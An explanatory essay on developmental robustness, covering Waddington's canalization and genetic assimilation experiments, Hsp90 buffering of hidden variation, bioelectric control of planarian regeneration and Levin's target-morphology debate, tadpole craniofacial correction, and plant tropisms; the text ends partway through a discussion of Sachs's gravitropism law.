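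Flies from the highlands of Ethiopia have larger wings than lowland flies. When researchers exposed both to a chemical that causes mutations, the highland strains produced 26 times as many new wing abnormalities. In crosses between the two populations, large wings and fragile development tended to go together, so the genes that enlarged the wing had probably weakened its buffering.

### The landscape

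Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a sloping landscape of branching valleys. The ball represents a piece of the embryo, and each valley leads to one kind of tissue. A ball nudged up the side of its valley rolls back to the floor further down, so steep sides stand for strong canalization. In another drawing he showed the landscape from below, pulled into shape by ropes tied to pegs that represent genes. Many ropes hold each valley in place, so cutting one may hardly change it.

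One equation captures most of the picture:

dx/dt = ax − x³ + s

Here x is the state of a cell, s is a signal from outside, and a rises slowly during development. With no signal, the cell has one resting state, at x = 0, when a = −1. When a reaches 3, the cell has two resting states, at x = −1.73 and x = +1.73, with a ridge between them at x = 0.

When a = 3, a cell in the left valley rests at −1.73. A signal of s = 1 moves it to −1.53, and it returns when the signal stops. The left valley disappears at s = 2, so a signal of s = 3 sends the cell to the right, where it stays after the signal stops. But a signal of only 0.1 sends the cell to the right if it is present while the single valley is splitting into two. A canalized system can therefore be very sensitive for a short time and hard to move afterwards.

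Brückner and Tkačik (2025), in *Marr's three levels for embryonic development*, class Waddington's landscape as an algorithm, meaning that it describes what cells do but not which molecules do it. They treat the valleys as the stable states of a dynamical system. The landscape can't represent the cycling states that some cells have, such as those of the circadian clock, because a ball can't keep rolling downhill in a circle.

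For decades the landscape was only a drawing. In 2022 Meritxell Sáez, James Briscoe, David Rand and their colleagues fitted one to data from mouse embryonic stem cells. They exposed the cells to different combinations of signals, measured what proportion reached each fate, and searched for landscapes that would produce those proportions. The fitted landscape accurately predicted the outcomes of signal combinations. It contained two kinds of decision. In one, the cell's valley has a separate exit to each of two fates, and the signal determines which opens. In the other, the valley has a single exit, and the signal determines where it leads.

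This is good evidence that a landscape can summarize how cells choose. It is less informative about canalization in Waddington's full sense, because the experiment varied the signals but not the genes.

### Flies that lose a wing vein

Waddington wanted to know whether selection could canalize a form that at first appeared only in an unusual environment. He used a wild Edinburgh strain of fruit flies, all of which, under normal conditions, had a short crossvein joining two of the long veins near the back of the wing. But when he kept 17-to-23-hour-old pupae at 40 °C for four hours, 34% of the adults had a gap in this crossvein or lacked it. Geneticists call such a change a phenocopy, because it looks like the effect of a known mutation although the environment produced it.

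He then bred two lines, one only from flies with a broken or missing crossvein and the other only from flies that still had normal wings. He gave both lines the heat shock in every generation.

| Generation | Affected by heat, bred from affected flies | Affected by heat, bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
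| 20 | 97.6% | 22.6% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

The jump at generation 5 occurred partly because he began using only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age. He could not explain why the second line became more responsive again after generation 16.

In each generation Waddington also examined flies from the first line that had never been heated. They were all normal until generation 14, when a few crossveinless flies appeared. By generation 16, 1 to 2% were crossveinless. He bred from these flies without heat shock, and in four of the resulting lines, between 67% and 95% of the flies were crossveinless at 25 °C. He used the term genetic assimilation for this process, in which a character that once needed an extreme environment comes to appear in an ordinary one.

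In 1956 he reported the same result for a more drastic change. Flies have one pair of wings, with a pair of small balancing organs behind them. If ether vapour reaches the eggs at the right time, some of the flies develop wing-like structures in place of the balancing organs, as flies with the mutation *bithorax* do. After about 20 generations of ether and selection, some flies developed this form without ether. Geneticists later repeated the selection on another strain. They raised the response to ether from 13% to 45% in eight generations, and lowered it steadily when they bred from resistant flies.

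### Why the flies did not inherit what heat did to them

Selection on existing genetic differences can explain these results, although they look like the inheritance of acquired characters, the old idea that changes in a parent's body pass to its offspring. The founding flies already differed in genes that affect the crossvein, but these differences had no visible effect at 25 °C. Heat made some of them visible. By breeding from the affected flies, Waddington concentrated the genetic variants that weaken the crossvein, until flies had enough of them to lack the crossvein even without heat.

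The table contains the simplest evidence for this. Both lines received the same heat shocks, but the crossveinless trait became more common in one and less common in the other. If the effect of heat were inherited directly, the trait should also have become more common in the line bred from normal flies.

Waddington also tried to assimilate the bithorax form starting from inbred flies, which have little genetic variation. Denis Noble's *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes Waddington's report that these attempts were "quite unsuccessful". In 1959, K. G. Bateman repeated the crossvein experiment with a strain that had no genetic variation, and the response did not increase. Noble thinks textbooks still undervalue Waddington by treating genetic assimilation as ordinary evolution of plasticity, the capacity to develop differently in different environments. Noble is right that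 Waddington showed how selection can make a particular acquired character hereditary, but the process works entirely through genes that were already there.

The character wasn't an adaptation to heat either, since Waddington chose it arbitrarily from several deformities that heat produced. To show that the process could work on a useful trait, he later raised larvae in increasingly salty food for 21 generations and bred from the survivors. According to Nijhout (2025), in *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes in the development*, these flies had much larger anal papillae (organs that regulate salt) and tolerated up to twice the salt concentration of sea water.

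*Evolution of genetic assimilation* gives a threshold explanation of the crossvein result. In this model, the vein fails when some factor in the pupa exceeds a threshold C, and heat lowers the threshold to H. The amount of the factor varies among flies, and selection raises the average.

If the factor follows a bell curve of constant width, Waddington's figures allow a rough estimate of the distance between the thresholds. At generation 16, 85% of heated flies were affected, so the average was about 1.0 standard deviation above H. Between 1 and 2% of unheated flies were affected, so it was about 2.2 below C. The thresholds are therefore about 3.2 standard deviations apart. In the founding stock, 34% of heated flies were affected, so the average was 0.4 below H and 3.6 below C. Only one unheated fly in several thousand would then lose the vein, so it's not surprising that Waddington saw none.

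### Whether assimilation needs canalization

In that calculation, selection moves an average past a threshold, as it might for any trait, and buffering plays no part. Waddington himself made the stronger claim that selection also stabilized the new form, deepening a new valley until development followed it without the heat.

His data offer little support for this, because the assimilated flies were sensitive to temperature. The line with 67% crossveinless flies at 25 °C had 99% at 18 °C, and a line in which he had tried to keep the character rare went from 19% to 91%. He also looked for a division between genes that dug the new valley and genes that switched development into it, but conceded that there was little evidence of one.

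A later group of geneticists repeated the experiment on a larger scale, starting with descendants of wild flies from an orchard in Michigan. They bred six lines from affected flies, three from normal flies and others without selection. In fewer than 25 generations, all six lines bred from affected flies produced crossveinless flies without heat. If Waddington was right, lines partway through this change should be unusually easy to disturb, because they have left one valley but not yet settled in another. The researchers exposed the lines to a chemical that causes mutations and counted abnormal wings. They also raised the lines at different temperatures and measured the size and shape of their wings. The lines in transition were no more sensitive to mutation than the others, and all the lines responded to temperature in much the same way.

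So flies can assimilate a character without any detectable change in canalization. The researchers describe their test for small random differences between flies as weaker than their other tests, and selection for many more generations might still stabilize a new form. But the speed of assimilation, which impressed people most, doesn't require such stabilization.

The same experiment addressed another dispute, over whether the variation was present at the start. In 2017 Laura Fanti, Lucia Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure and sequenced DNA from the resulting flies. Genes to Genomes, a blog on genetics research, reports that they focused on four abnormal forms and concluded that new mutations can also drive assimilation. They found deletions and insertions of mobile DNA, which can copy or move itself to new places, that the parent flies did not have. Kasinathan, Ahmad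 and Malik (2017), in *Waddington Redux*, present this as evidence that new mutations underlie assimilation.

New mutations can't be the main cause of the crossvein result. A new mutation with a large effect would spread quickly through a line and carry the neighboring DNA with it, which would erase variation in that region. Sequencing the Michigan lines showed no large regions without variation. When the researchers crossed assimilated lines with one another, the offspring were nearly as likely to lack the vein as their parents. If each line had depended on its own new recessive mutation, most of the offspring would have had the vein. For the same mutations to arise separately in every line, flies would have to mutate at least a thousand times faster than they do.

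Both processes probably occur, and which one matters more depends on the character. Many genes of small effect contribute to a broken crossvein. In Waddington's bithorax flies, geneticists traced part of the effect to a single inherited condition in the mothers, but could not tell whether it arose during the selection or was already present at low frequency in the founding stock. Heat at most increased the supply of mutations and did not direct them toward anything useful.

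### Hsp90 and hidden variation

Waddington exposed what geneticists call cryptic genetic variation, which has little or no effect in the conditions a population usually meets but produces heritable differences in unusual ones. In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, three of six available cells normally form the vulva, and wild strains hardly differ in this result. But the strains differ twofold in the activity of one of the signals that cause cells to form the vulva, and they responded differently when researchers destroyed the cell that sends another of these signals.

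The protein Hsp90 became the best-known candidate mechanism for hiding such variation. It is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shape and keeps them from clumping. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, explain that Hsp90 mostly binds proteins that carry signals inside the cell, keeping them ready until a signal arrives. It makes up as much as 1 to 2% of a cell's soluble protein. When heat damages other proteins, Hsp90 binds those too, leaving less for the signalling proteins. Its buffering should therefore weaken under stress.

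Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported in 1998 that fruit flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene sometimes had deformed eyes, wings, legs or other parts. Flies given a drug that blocks Hsp90 had similar defects. The deformity depended on the strain. Affected flies passed similar defects to their offspring, and selective breeding made the defects more common. After several generations of selection, the defects appeared in flies whose Hsp90 worked normally. This is another case of genetic assimilation, though Nijhout calls it partial.

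In 2002 Christine Queitsch, Todd Sangster and Lindquist gave low doses of Hsp90 inhibitors to seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed. *Arabidopsis* usually fertilizes itself, so plants of one strain are almost genetically identical. Different strains developed different abnormalities, such as oddly shaped leaves or roots. Plants of the same strain also became less alike, which suggests that Hsp90 protects development from chance as well as from genetic differences.

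According to the Hsp90 hypothesis, the protein works like a capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it. Mutations accumulate harmlessly while Hsp90 hides them, and stress exposes many at once. Biologists disagree about how it hides them. Nijhout writes that Hsp90 binds to defective proteins and blocks them. Rutherford and colleagues think that much of the hidden variation is in other proteins, which interact with the ones Hsp90 acts on. In their view, a slightly weak component doesn't matter until the signal passing through it fades. Their explanation seems more likely, because Hsp90 acts on a limited set of proteins and the deformities are so varied.

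### What the capacitor stores

The hypothesis assumes that Hsp90 reduces the effects of mutations in general. Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues tested this in 2016 by measuring the shapes of yeast cells. In natural strains, Hsp90 tended to reduce the effects of genetic differences. But it tended to increase the effects of mutations that had arisen in the laboratory, where selection had little chance to remove any.

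A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that Hsp90 hides the effects of 40 out of 100 new mutations and exaggerates the effects of the other 60. Most mutations with visible effects are harmful, so selection removes, say, 54 of the exaggerated mutations but only 4 of the hidden ones. Of the 42 that remain, 36 are hidden. Disabling Hsp90 in a natural population would then show that it was hiding the effects of 86% of the remaining mutations, even though it exaggerated the effects of most new ones.

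This is a serious objection to calling Hsp90, or any other protein, a general buffer. It is a weaker objection to the idea of stored variation, since the 36 hidden mutations still exist and their effects still appear when Hsp90 fails. Much of the evidence for canalization has come from disturbing natural populations and watching the variation increase. The yeast result shows why that isn't enough, and why new mutations, like those in the Ethiopian flies, are a better test.

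The other objection is that some of the flies' deformities may have come from new mutations rather than hidden variants. Valeria Specchia and colleagues reported in 2010 that Hsp90 helps to make the small RNA molecules that keep mobile DNA inactive in the cells that become eggs and sperm. If Hsp90 is impaired, mobile DNA can jump into genes and break them.

Some of the variants may well be new mutations caused by mobile DNA. But it takes a larger loss of Hsp90 to release mobile DNA than to reveal hidden variation, and in yeast, researchers have confirmed that some of the variants were there before they blocked Hsp90. The dependence on strain is also hard to explain by new mutations, which should occur at random. Rutherford and colleagues report that the hidden variants are surprisingly common in flies that look normal.

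### Whether canalization is an adaptation

Waddington believed that selection for a reliable developmental outcome had produced canalization. The alternative is that complicated systems are robust whether or not robustness helped organisms survive.

Geneticists had already had this argument about dominance. Most harmful mutations are recessive, so an animal with one normal copy of the gene is usually healthy. In the late 1920s Ronald Fisher proposed that selection had favoured other genes that suppress the effect of the harmful copy. Sewall Wright thought the chemistry of enzymes was enough to explain dominance. Suppose a cell makes a pigment in ten steps, each with its own enzyme, and each step resists the flow like a length of pipe. If each step has a resistance of 1, the flow is 1/10. If a mutation halves the amount of one enzyme, the resistance of that step becomes 2 and the flow becomes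 1/11, so the cell makes only 9% less pigment.

Wright turned out to be right. In 1991 H. Allen Orr pointed out that mutations are mostly recessive even in *Chlamydomonas*, an alga that spends most of its life with a single copy of each gene. Selection could hardly have produced protection for cells with one good and one bad copy, because such cells almost never occur in this species.

Selection for buffering against mutations in a single gene is also weak. If harmful mutations in a gene arise in one animal in 100,000 per generation, a second gene that hid them completely would raise average fitness by only about one part in 100,000, and in most populations chance would overwhelm such a small advantage. A gene that hid mutations in thousands of other genes would have a larger advantage. Temperature affects every animal, so selection for buffering against it can be strong, and the resulting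 mechanism may hide genetic differences as a side effect.

Hsp90 fits this account. Rutherford and colleagues think its original function was almost certainly to refold proteins after stress, and say their hypothesis doesn't depend on whether its control of variation is an adaptation or a by-product. Flies also have a backup stretch of DNA that helps switch on the gene *shavenbaby*. They hardly need it in comfortable conditions, but without it the gene's pattern of activity becomes abnormal at stressful temperatures. Selection plausibly preserved it because it prevents this.

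The homeostatic networks that Nijhout describes hide variation in another way. Their output barely changes over some range of inputs, which he calls a homeostatic plateau. His main example is the network of reactions that uses the vitamin folate and supplies material for DNA. In his mathematical model, feedback keeps the rate of DNA synthesis almost constant even when an important enzyme has only 35% of its usual activity. Weakening one of the feedbacks in the model, or removing vitamin B12, tilts the plateau, and enzyme differences that previously had no effect begin to affect the outcome.

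### When the buffer fails

Nijhout argues that populations must hold huge amounts of cryptic variation, and that new forms often begin when an environmental change disrupts a buffer and exposes some of this variation, which selection then refines. He and Yuichiro Suzuki showed that selection can either fix one form or produce a reliable switch between two. They worked with a black mutant strain of the tobacco hornworm, which is normally green, and found that heat shock turned some of the caterpillars partly green. After 13 generations of selection, one line was black at every temperature, while another was green above 28.5 °C and black below it.

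Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner, and the best of it concerns eye size. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has a river form with normal eyes and a blind cave form. Nicolas Rohner and colleagues reported in 2013 that blocking Hsp90 in river fish made their eye size more variable, and that breeding from the small-eyed ones produced fish with small eyes even when Hsp90 was working. Cave water contains less dissolved salt than river water, and raising river fish in similarly low-salt water put a strain on Hsp90 and exposed the same variation. More recently, Joachim Kurtz and colleagues lowered Hsp90 in red flour beetles and obtained a small-eyed form that was inherited without further treatment. Under constant light, these beetles reproduced better than their normal-eyed siblings.

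These cases counter the objection that the forms released by impairing Hsp90 are always monstrous, but they don't show that the release is usually helpful. In the Michigan lines, flies selected to be crossveinless survived less well than others in some conditions, and the trait became rarer once selection stopped. Any stock of hidden variants will include harmful ones that have persisted only because nothing exposed them.

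Buffering therefore makes outcomes reliable for now but lets hidden variation build up, which appears when the buffer fails. As a result, two populations can share a target set in ordinary conditions but differ outside them. Neither Waddington's founding stock nor the line he bred from normal flies had any crossveinless flies without heat. After four hours at 40 °C, 34% of the founding stock were crossveinless, compared with 7% of the other line by generation 16.

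## Regeneration and the idea of a target shape

An adult fruit fly that lacks a wing vein never grows one, but a planarian, a freshwater flatworm about a centimetre long, can replace almost any part of its body. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* notes that biologists have documented almost every conceivable cut, and that most of the pieces became complete worms. A piece from the middle grows a head at the front and a tail at the back, and its old tissue rearranges until the small new worm has normal proportions.

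Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that the cells of a regenerating animal work together towards a target shape that the body stores and experimenters can change. On the rival account, signals between cells settle into a stable pattern, and nothing in the animal represents its overall shape.

### How a fragment becomes a worm

New planarian tissue comes from neoblasts, dividing cells that live in most parts of the body. At least some are pluripotent, meaning their descendants can become any type of cell. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* describes how neoblasts migrate, divide and replace missing cell types after an injury. The tip of the head, in front of the eyes, has no neoblasts, and a piece cut from there cannot regenerate.

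Neoblasts supply the cells, but something else must determine whether a wound produces a head or a tail. *Nuclear receptor NR4A is required for patterning* describes a set of position control genes, each active in only part of the body and most of them in muscle. Their products act as positional information, the kind of signal Wolpert proposed for embryos.

The best-known of these signals are the Wnt proteins, which promote tails. At a wound that faces forwards, Notum and other proteins block Wnt, and a head forms. If an experimenter blocks Wnt signalling throughout the worm, heads grow in place of tails. *Two FGFRL-Wnt circuits organize the planarian anteroposterior axis* describes the resulting animals as having two heads that face in opposite directions. Worms that lack the gene *ndl-3* or *wntP-2* grow extra mouths and feeding tubes in their trunks.

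A piece of a planarian can't regenerate if it is too small. In 1898 Thomas Hunt Morgan put the smallest piece that could regenerate at 1/279 of the worm, and a later estimate put the minimum at about 10,000 cells. Proportions matter too. Very thin slices sometimes grow a head at each end without any treatment, perhaps because their two wounds are too close together for the signals that normally distinguish front from back to work.

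### Worms that keep two heads

Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, called its resting potential, and the inside is normally negative. Neighbouring cells can share this voltage through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between cells. Bioelectric signalling is the influence of these voltages on what cells do.

In *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009) found that gap junctions help determine which end of a planarian fragment becomes the head. When they silenced three genes for gap junction proteins, or blocked the channels with the chemical octanol, heads with brains grew at wounds that should have produced tails. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, but the two-headed worms grew two heads again when the researchers later cut them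 in plain water.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) removed the heads and tails from worms of a clonal strain, which were genetically almost identical, and kept the trunks in octanol for three days. After three weeks, 25% of the 593 trunks had grown two heads, 72% looked normal, and most of the rest were eyeless blobs. The octanol seemed not to have affected the normal-looking worms, so the researchers tested this by cutting them again.

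| Worm before cutting | Treatment after cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never treated | Water | All have one head |
| Never treated | Octanol | 25% have two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 23% have two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% have two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Ion pump inhibitor | 1% have two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | All have two heads |
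| Two-headed | Ion pump inhibitor | 34% have one head |

The normal-looking worms had therefore changed in some way that only another cut revealed. Each seems to have roughly a one-in-four chance of regenerating with two heads when cut, since Durant and colleagues report about the same proportion in later rounds. If instead about a quarter of the worms had been altered and the rest untouched, the first recut would have picked out all the altered ones, and recutting the single-headed worms would have given no more two-headed worms. Durant and colleagues also found that two neighbouring pieces from the same worm could turn out differently. Because two-headed worms never switch back in plain water, only about 32 of 100 normal-looking worms would still have one head after four rounds of cutting.

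The researchers then looked for internal differences in the normal-looking worms. Several genes that mark heads were active only at the front, a gene that marks tails was active at the back, and neoblasts were distributed as usual. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that cells near the tail were depolarized (less negative inside than usual), like cells in a head.

To test whether the voltage matters, the researchers cut two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes the cells' voltage more negative. A third of the worms grew back with one head and a tail, and these worms did so again in at least four further rounds of cutting without the drug.

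This is good evidence that voltage affects the choice between head and tail. In 2019 Durant and colleagues reported that depolarizing a wound during its first three hours changed gene activity by the sixth hour and led to two heads. The evidence that the worm stores the choice in voltage is weaker. The dye shows only the outermost layers of cells. The researchers also measured only worms that went on to grow two heads, so the data can't show whether the voltage differs between those and the worms that grew one. They tested only a few genes, and they acknowledge that some undiscovered head-determining gene might differ.

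### Faces that correct themselves

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of cells in clawed frog embryos, which gave the tadpoles a wide range of facial defects. They then tracked landmarks on each face. Over the first few months, displaced jaws and branchial arches, which support the gills, moved close to their normal places. These organs could not have been following their usual paths, because they started from positions that normal development never produces.

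Some later accounts place this correction at metamorphosis, when the tadpole turns into a frog. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* that it happens earlier and does not depend on thyroid hormone, which drives metamorphosis. They caused defects in four other ways, three with chemicals and one by blocking cartilage formation, then scored the facial cartilage at several stages.

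More than 60% of tadpoles treated with the drug thioridazine had severe cartilage defects at first, but only 13% did later. Among tadpoles exposed to ethanol, the share fell from 24% to 12%. When researchers blocked cartilage formation, the share with visible defects fell from about 80% to 43%. But between 90% and 98% of tadpoles treated with the drug ICI 118,551 had severe defects at every stage. Many of them lacked pieces of cartilage, and tadpoles of this age apparently reshape misplaced cartilage but don't make missing pieces.

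Missing pieces can't be the only reason recovery fails. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared tadpoles given thioridazine with tadpoles given ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The faces of the thioridazine tadpoles again largely recovered. Those of the ivermectin tadpoles stayed abnormal or grew worse, and the lower jaw cartilage worsened in every animal measured. Their eyes were normal in shape at first but later became abnormal, so these faces were moving away from the normal form.

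### Newts with large cells

An organ can also keep its normal size when its cells are abnormal in size. The embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newt and salamander larvae with extra sets of chromosomes, which make cells larger. According to BioNumbers' *Ratio between cell number in tetraploid and cell number in diploid salamander*, animals with four sets instead of two have cells twice as large and half as many, and their organs are the normal size.

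*Maintenance of Normal Structure in Heteroploid Salamander Larvae* (Fankhauser, 1945) reports that the larvae compensate for changes in cell size by adjusting both cell number and cell shape. Adjusting number alone would not preserve a kidney tubule, whose wall is one cell thick. If its cells doubled in volume and kept their shape, each would be 1.26 times as thick, and so would the wall. To keep the wall at its original thickness, each cell must spread to cover twice the area, becoming 1.41 times as wide and as long. A ring of ten cells then becomes a ring of about seven. In Fankhauser's larvae with five sets of chromosomes, only a few cells fitted around the tubule, and they curved around its central channel.

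The compensation is imperfect. One salamander with a single set of chromosomes completed metamorphosis with more cells than normal in most of its organs, but most of the organs were still smaller than normal.

Fankhauser's results rule out any explanation in which a tubule stops widening after a fixed number of cell divisions. They don't require a stored width, because a chemical that spreads from a source and fades over a fixed distance would set boundaries in micrometres, however many cells that distance contained.

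### Levin's account

Durant and colleagues define target morphology as the anatomy that, once reached, causes regenerative growth and remodelling to stop. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin calls it the set point of anatomical homeostasis. On this view, cells detect how far the body is from its target and act to reduce the difference until it is gone, as a thermostat does with temperature. Levin calls the target a goal and means this literally, in the sense that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave to purpose. He applies the same reasoning to tumours.

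Levin takes one example from deer farming. If a branch of an antler is wounded, the deer sheds the antler as usual, but an extra point can grow at the same place the next year and for years afterwards. Levin argues that cells in the scalp must keep a record of where the wound was. He also points out that some planarians reproduce by splitting and accumulate mutations throughout their bodies, yet still regenerate the right anatomy almost every time. He concludes that DNA alone does not determine the form.

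*On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a paper Levin co-wrote, says that groups of cells "navigate morphospace", the space of possible anatomies, and find new routes to the same target. It calls cells agents and the body a "multiscale competency architecture", in which every level from molecules to organs solves its own problems.

### The rival account

*Muscle Cells Provide Instructions for Planarian Regeneration* proposes that genes active in particular regions of muscle regulate one another until they reach a stable pattern, which guides nearby neoblasts. When a cut removes part of the pattern, the remaining cells change their signals until the pattern is stable again. Growth ends when the signals stop changing. The worm has a target morphology as Durant and colleagues define it, but no part of the worm needs to contain a description of the whole.

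Two-headed worms are consistent with this account because a system of mutual regulation can have more than one stable pattern, just as the lac genes of *E. coli* can stay either on or off in the same surroundings. Octanol would then push the worm from one basin of attraction into another.

To explain their results, Durant and colleagues suppose that a signal travels from the head towards the tail through gap junctions and makes a tail overwhelmingly likely to form at the rear wound. In their model, octanol interrupts the signal, so the processes that build heads and tails compete at that wound, and a head sometimes forms. If a tail forms instead, it is depolarized, which prevents the signal from starting again, and the competition repeats after the next cut. They call this a pattern memory, but it stores a state, as a light switch does, and contains nothing like a picture of a worm.

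This explanation also fits the normal-looking worms better than a stored target does. A worm with a stored target should grow the number of heads the target specifies, whether one or two. A worm that can grow either number, with fixed odds, seems to have lost the influence that used to determine how many heads it grew.

### Experiments that could decide

Both accounts predict that fragments become whole worms, that displaced jaws can recover and that tubules keep their width. They differ most clearly over a piece cut from between the middle and one head of a two-headed worm, which the main experiment did not test. Durant and colleagues removed both heads from each two-headed worm and kept the middle, and all 100 of these pieces grew two heads. If the whole body stores "two heads" as its target, the untested piece should also grow two heads. If only the local direction of the signals persists,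 it should grow a head at one end and a tail at the other, as part of an ordinary front half would.

The evidence so far is mixed. Durant and colleagues report that two-headed worms stay two-headed after they split spontaneously. This favours a stored target if the pieces without the middle also grew two heads. But Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), including Levin, built a computer model of head and tail formation in planarians and tested it with cuts that diverted nerve cords. They concluded that the nervous system helps to direct the body's axis. If so, the direction of the nerves in a two-headed worm could preserve the two-headed form without any record of the whole.

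Another test is how many shapes experimenters can produce by changing the voltage. If voltage encodes anatomy as a map does, they should be able to specify many shapes, including ones that no flatworm has ever had, but if it only selects among stable patterns, the number should be small. So far they have produced only a few. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes two-headed and headless worms, along with changes in shape and size.

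*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol made one species of planarian grow heads shaped like those of other species. Within several weeks these heads changed back to the normal shape, although nobody had cut the worms again, but the change in the number of heads lasted. Levin can say that octanol rewrote the target for head number but not the one for head shape. The rival account, that there are two stable numbers of heads but only one stable head shape for each species, seems simpler.

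The ivermectin tadpoles are a harder case for Levin, because a system that reduces its distance from a target should not increase it. He could answer that the drug damaged the machinery for detecting or correcting errors, just as a house with a working thermostat goes cold when its furnace breaks. That may be true, but until someone identifies the damaged part independently, the answer explains little, a weakness it shares with Driesch's entelechy.

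### Criticism and replication

In 2025 James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne published a general criticism of attempts to explain biology by agency, meaning the capacity for goal-directed activity. They argued that feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection explain the same phenomena better, and that there is no evidence that talk of agency improves experiments. Part of their criticism is aimed at the claim that agency has no mechanistic explanation. Levin does not make that claim, and he spends much of his time looking for the mechanism. Their charge that the vocabulary of agency adds nothing applies to him more directly.

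Hartl and colleagues defend the idea of a target shape on practical grounds. They argue that if tissues have large-scale set points, bioengineers may be able to change an anatomy by adjusting a few controls and leaving the detailed construction to the cells. The idea can suggest experiments such as the attempt to reset two-headed worms, though a biologist who thought of the voltage as a switch would have tried the same experiment.

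Their own evidence comes from a computer model in which identical simulated cells sit on a grid, and each updates its state from its neighbours' states by a shared rule. The researchers tuned the rule until a single cell grew into a chosen picture, then looked for coordinated changes to the rule that would stretch the picture. One change controlled its height and another its width, and the same changes worked on other pictures. This supports the idea that a complicated developmental system can have simple controls. But although the tuning used the whole picture, each cell responds only to its neighbours and holds no copy of the picture, so the model produces Levin's target shapes by means that the rival account would accept.

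Every octanol experiment described above comes from Levin's laboratory. Silencing the gap junction genes produces the same two-headed worms, so a side effect of octanol is an unlikely explanation. Several other laboratories have also produced two-headed worms by blocking Wnt signalling. Older work supports a role for electricity too. According to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*, Gordon Marsh and H. W. Beams controlled the head-to-tail direction of planarian fragments electrically in the 1940s and 1950s. The one-in-four chance in normal-looking worms is the result that most needs repeating in other laboratories. The tadpole result is better supported, because Pinet and Jones worked in a different laboratory, though at the same university.

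Levin's group sent planarian fragments to the International Space Station, and one came back with two heads. Outside biologists have disputed that spaceflight was the cause. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* reports that two-headed worms also appear on Earth, including four in one untreated culture. One two-headed worm from space is also too little evidence that the journey was responsible.

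### A living test of retargetability

The two-headed worm comes close to being retargetable in Flint's sense, which requires that the system lose no robustness. Three days in a weak octanol solution change the form that regeneration produces without changing the DNA, and the new form returned in all 100 worms that were cut again. A different drug can reverse the change. So an adult organism can sometimes acquire a new form without a change to the DNA in every cell, which Flint thought a grown tree would need.

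Octanol, however, redirects only a quarter of the trunks and leaves most of the others without a fixed outcome, which reduces robustness. The researchers also tested two-headed worms mainly by removing their heads, so nobody knows whether these worms withstand poisoning, starvation or heat as well as ordinary ones do.

The planarian also has few possible targets, whereas Flint's robot and the bacteria with altered CheR have many. Octanol switches a worm between forms that its cells could already make, and an untreated planarian occasionally develops two heads.

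## Plant growth toward light and the dispute over plant intelligence

A planarian restores its shape by making new cells and rearranging old ones. Plant cells have stiff walls and can't move, but if someone tips over a pot of bean seedlings, the stems curve upwards by growing faster on the lower side, then straighten until most of each stem points up again. Botanists call directed growth a tropism. Light sets the direction in phototropism, and gravity sets it in gravitropism.

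### How a shoot bends

Charles Darwin and his son Francis described how plants bend toward light in *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880). One experiment used coleoptiles, the sheaths that protect the first leaves of grass seedlings. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015) recount in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants* that Darwin covered different parts of the sheath and found that the tip detected light. The sheath bent all along its growing part, so some signal had to travel down from the tip.

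The signal turned out to be auxin, a hormone that makes cells lengthen. Proteins called phototropins respond to blue light, which is stronger on the side facing the lamp. More auxin then travels down the darker side, the cells there lengthen more, and the shoot curves towards the lamp. Seedlings of *Arabidopsis* detect light all along the growing part of the stem rather than only at the tip.

Plants sense gravity through statoliths, dense grains inside certain cells that sink to the lowest side. In a tilted shoot, more auxin moves to the lower side, and the shoot curves up. Chauvet, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Inclination not force is sensed by plants during shoot gravitropism*, used a centrifuge to vary the strength of gravity for four species and found that the response depended only on the angle of tilt. The older explanation was that the cells detect the weight of the grains, but *A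 new scenario for gravity detection in plants* (2017) proposes that they detect where the grains have settled. A tilted shoot's recovery is therefore robust to changes in the strength of gravity, at least over the range tested.

### Why sensing tilt is not enough

In 1882 the German botanist Julius Sachs concluded that a stem bends at a rate proportional to the sine of its tilt, so it bends fastest when horizontal. For small tilts the sine is nearly equal to the angle in radians, which gives

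∂C/∂t = −βA

A is the tilt from vertical at a point on the stem, C is the curvature there (how quickly the tilt changes along the stem), and β is the sensitivity to gravity. *A 2D model to study how secondary growth affects the self-supporting behaviour* notes that this law went largely unchallenged for over a century, although a plant that followed it could never come to rest upright.

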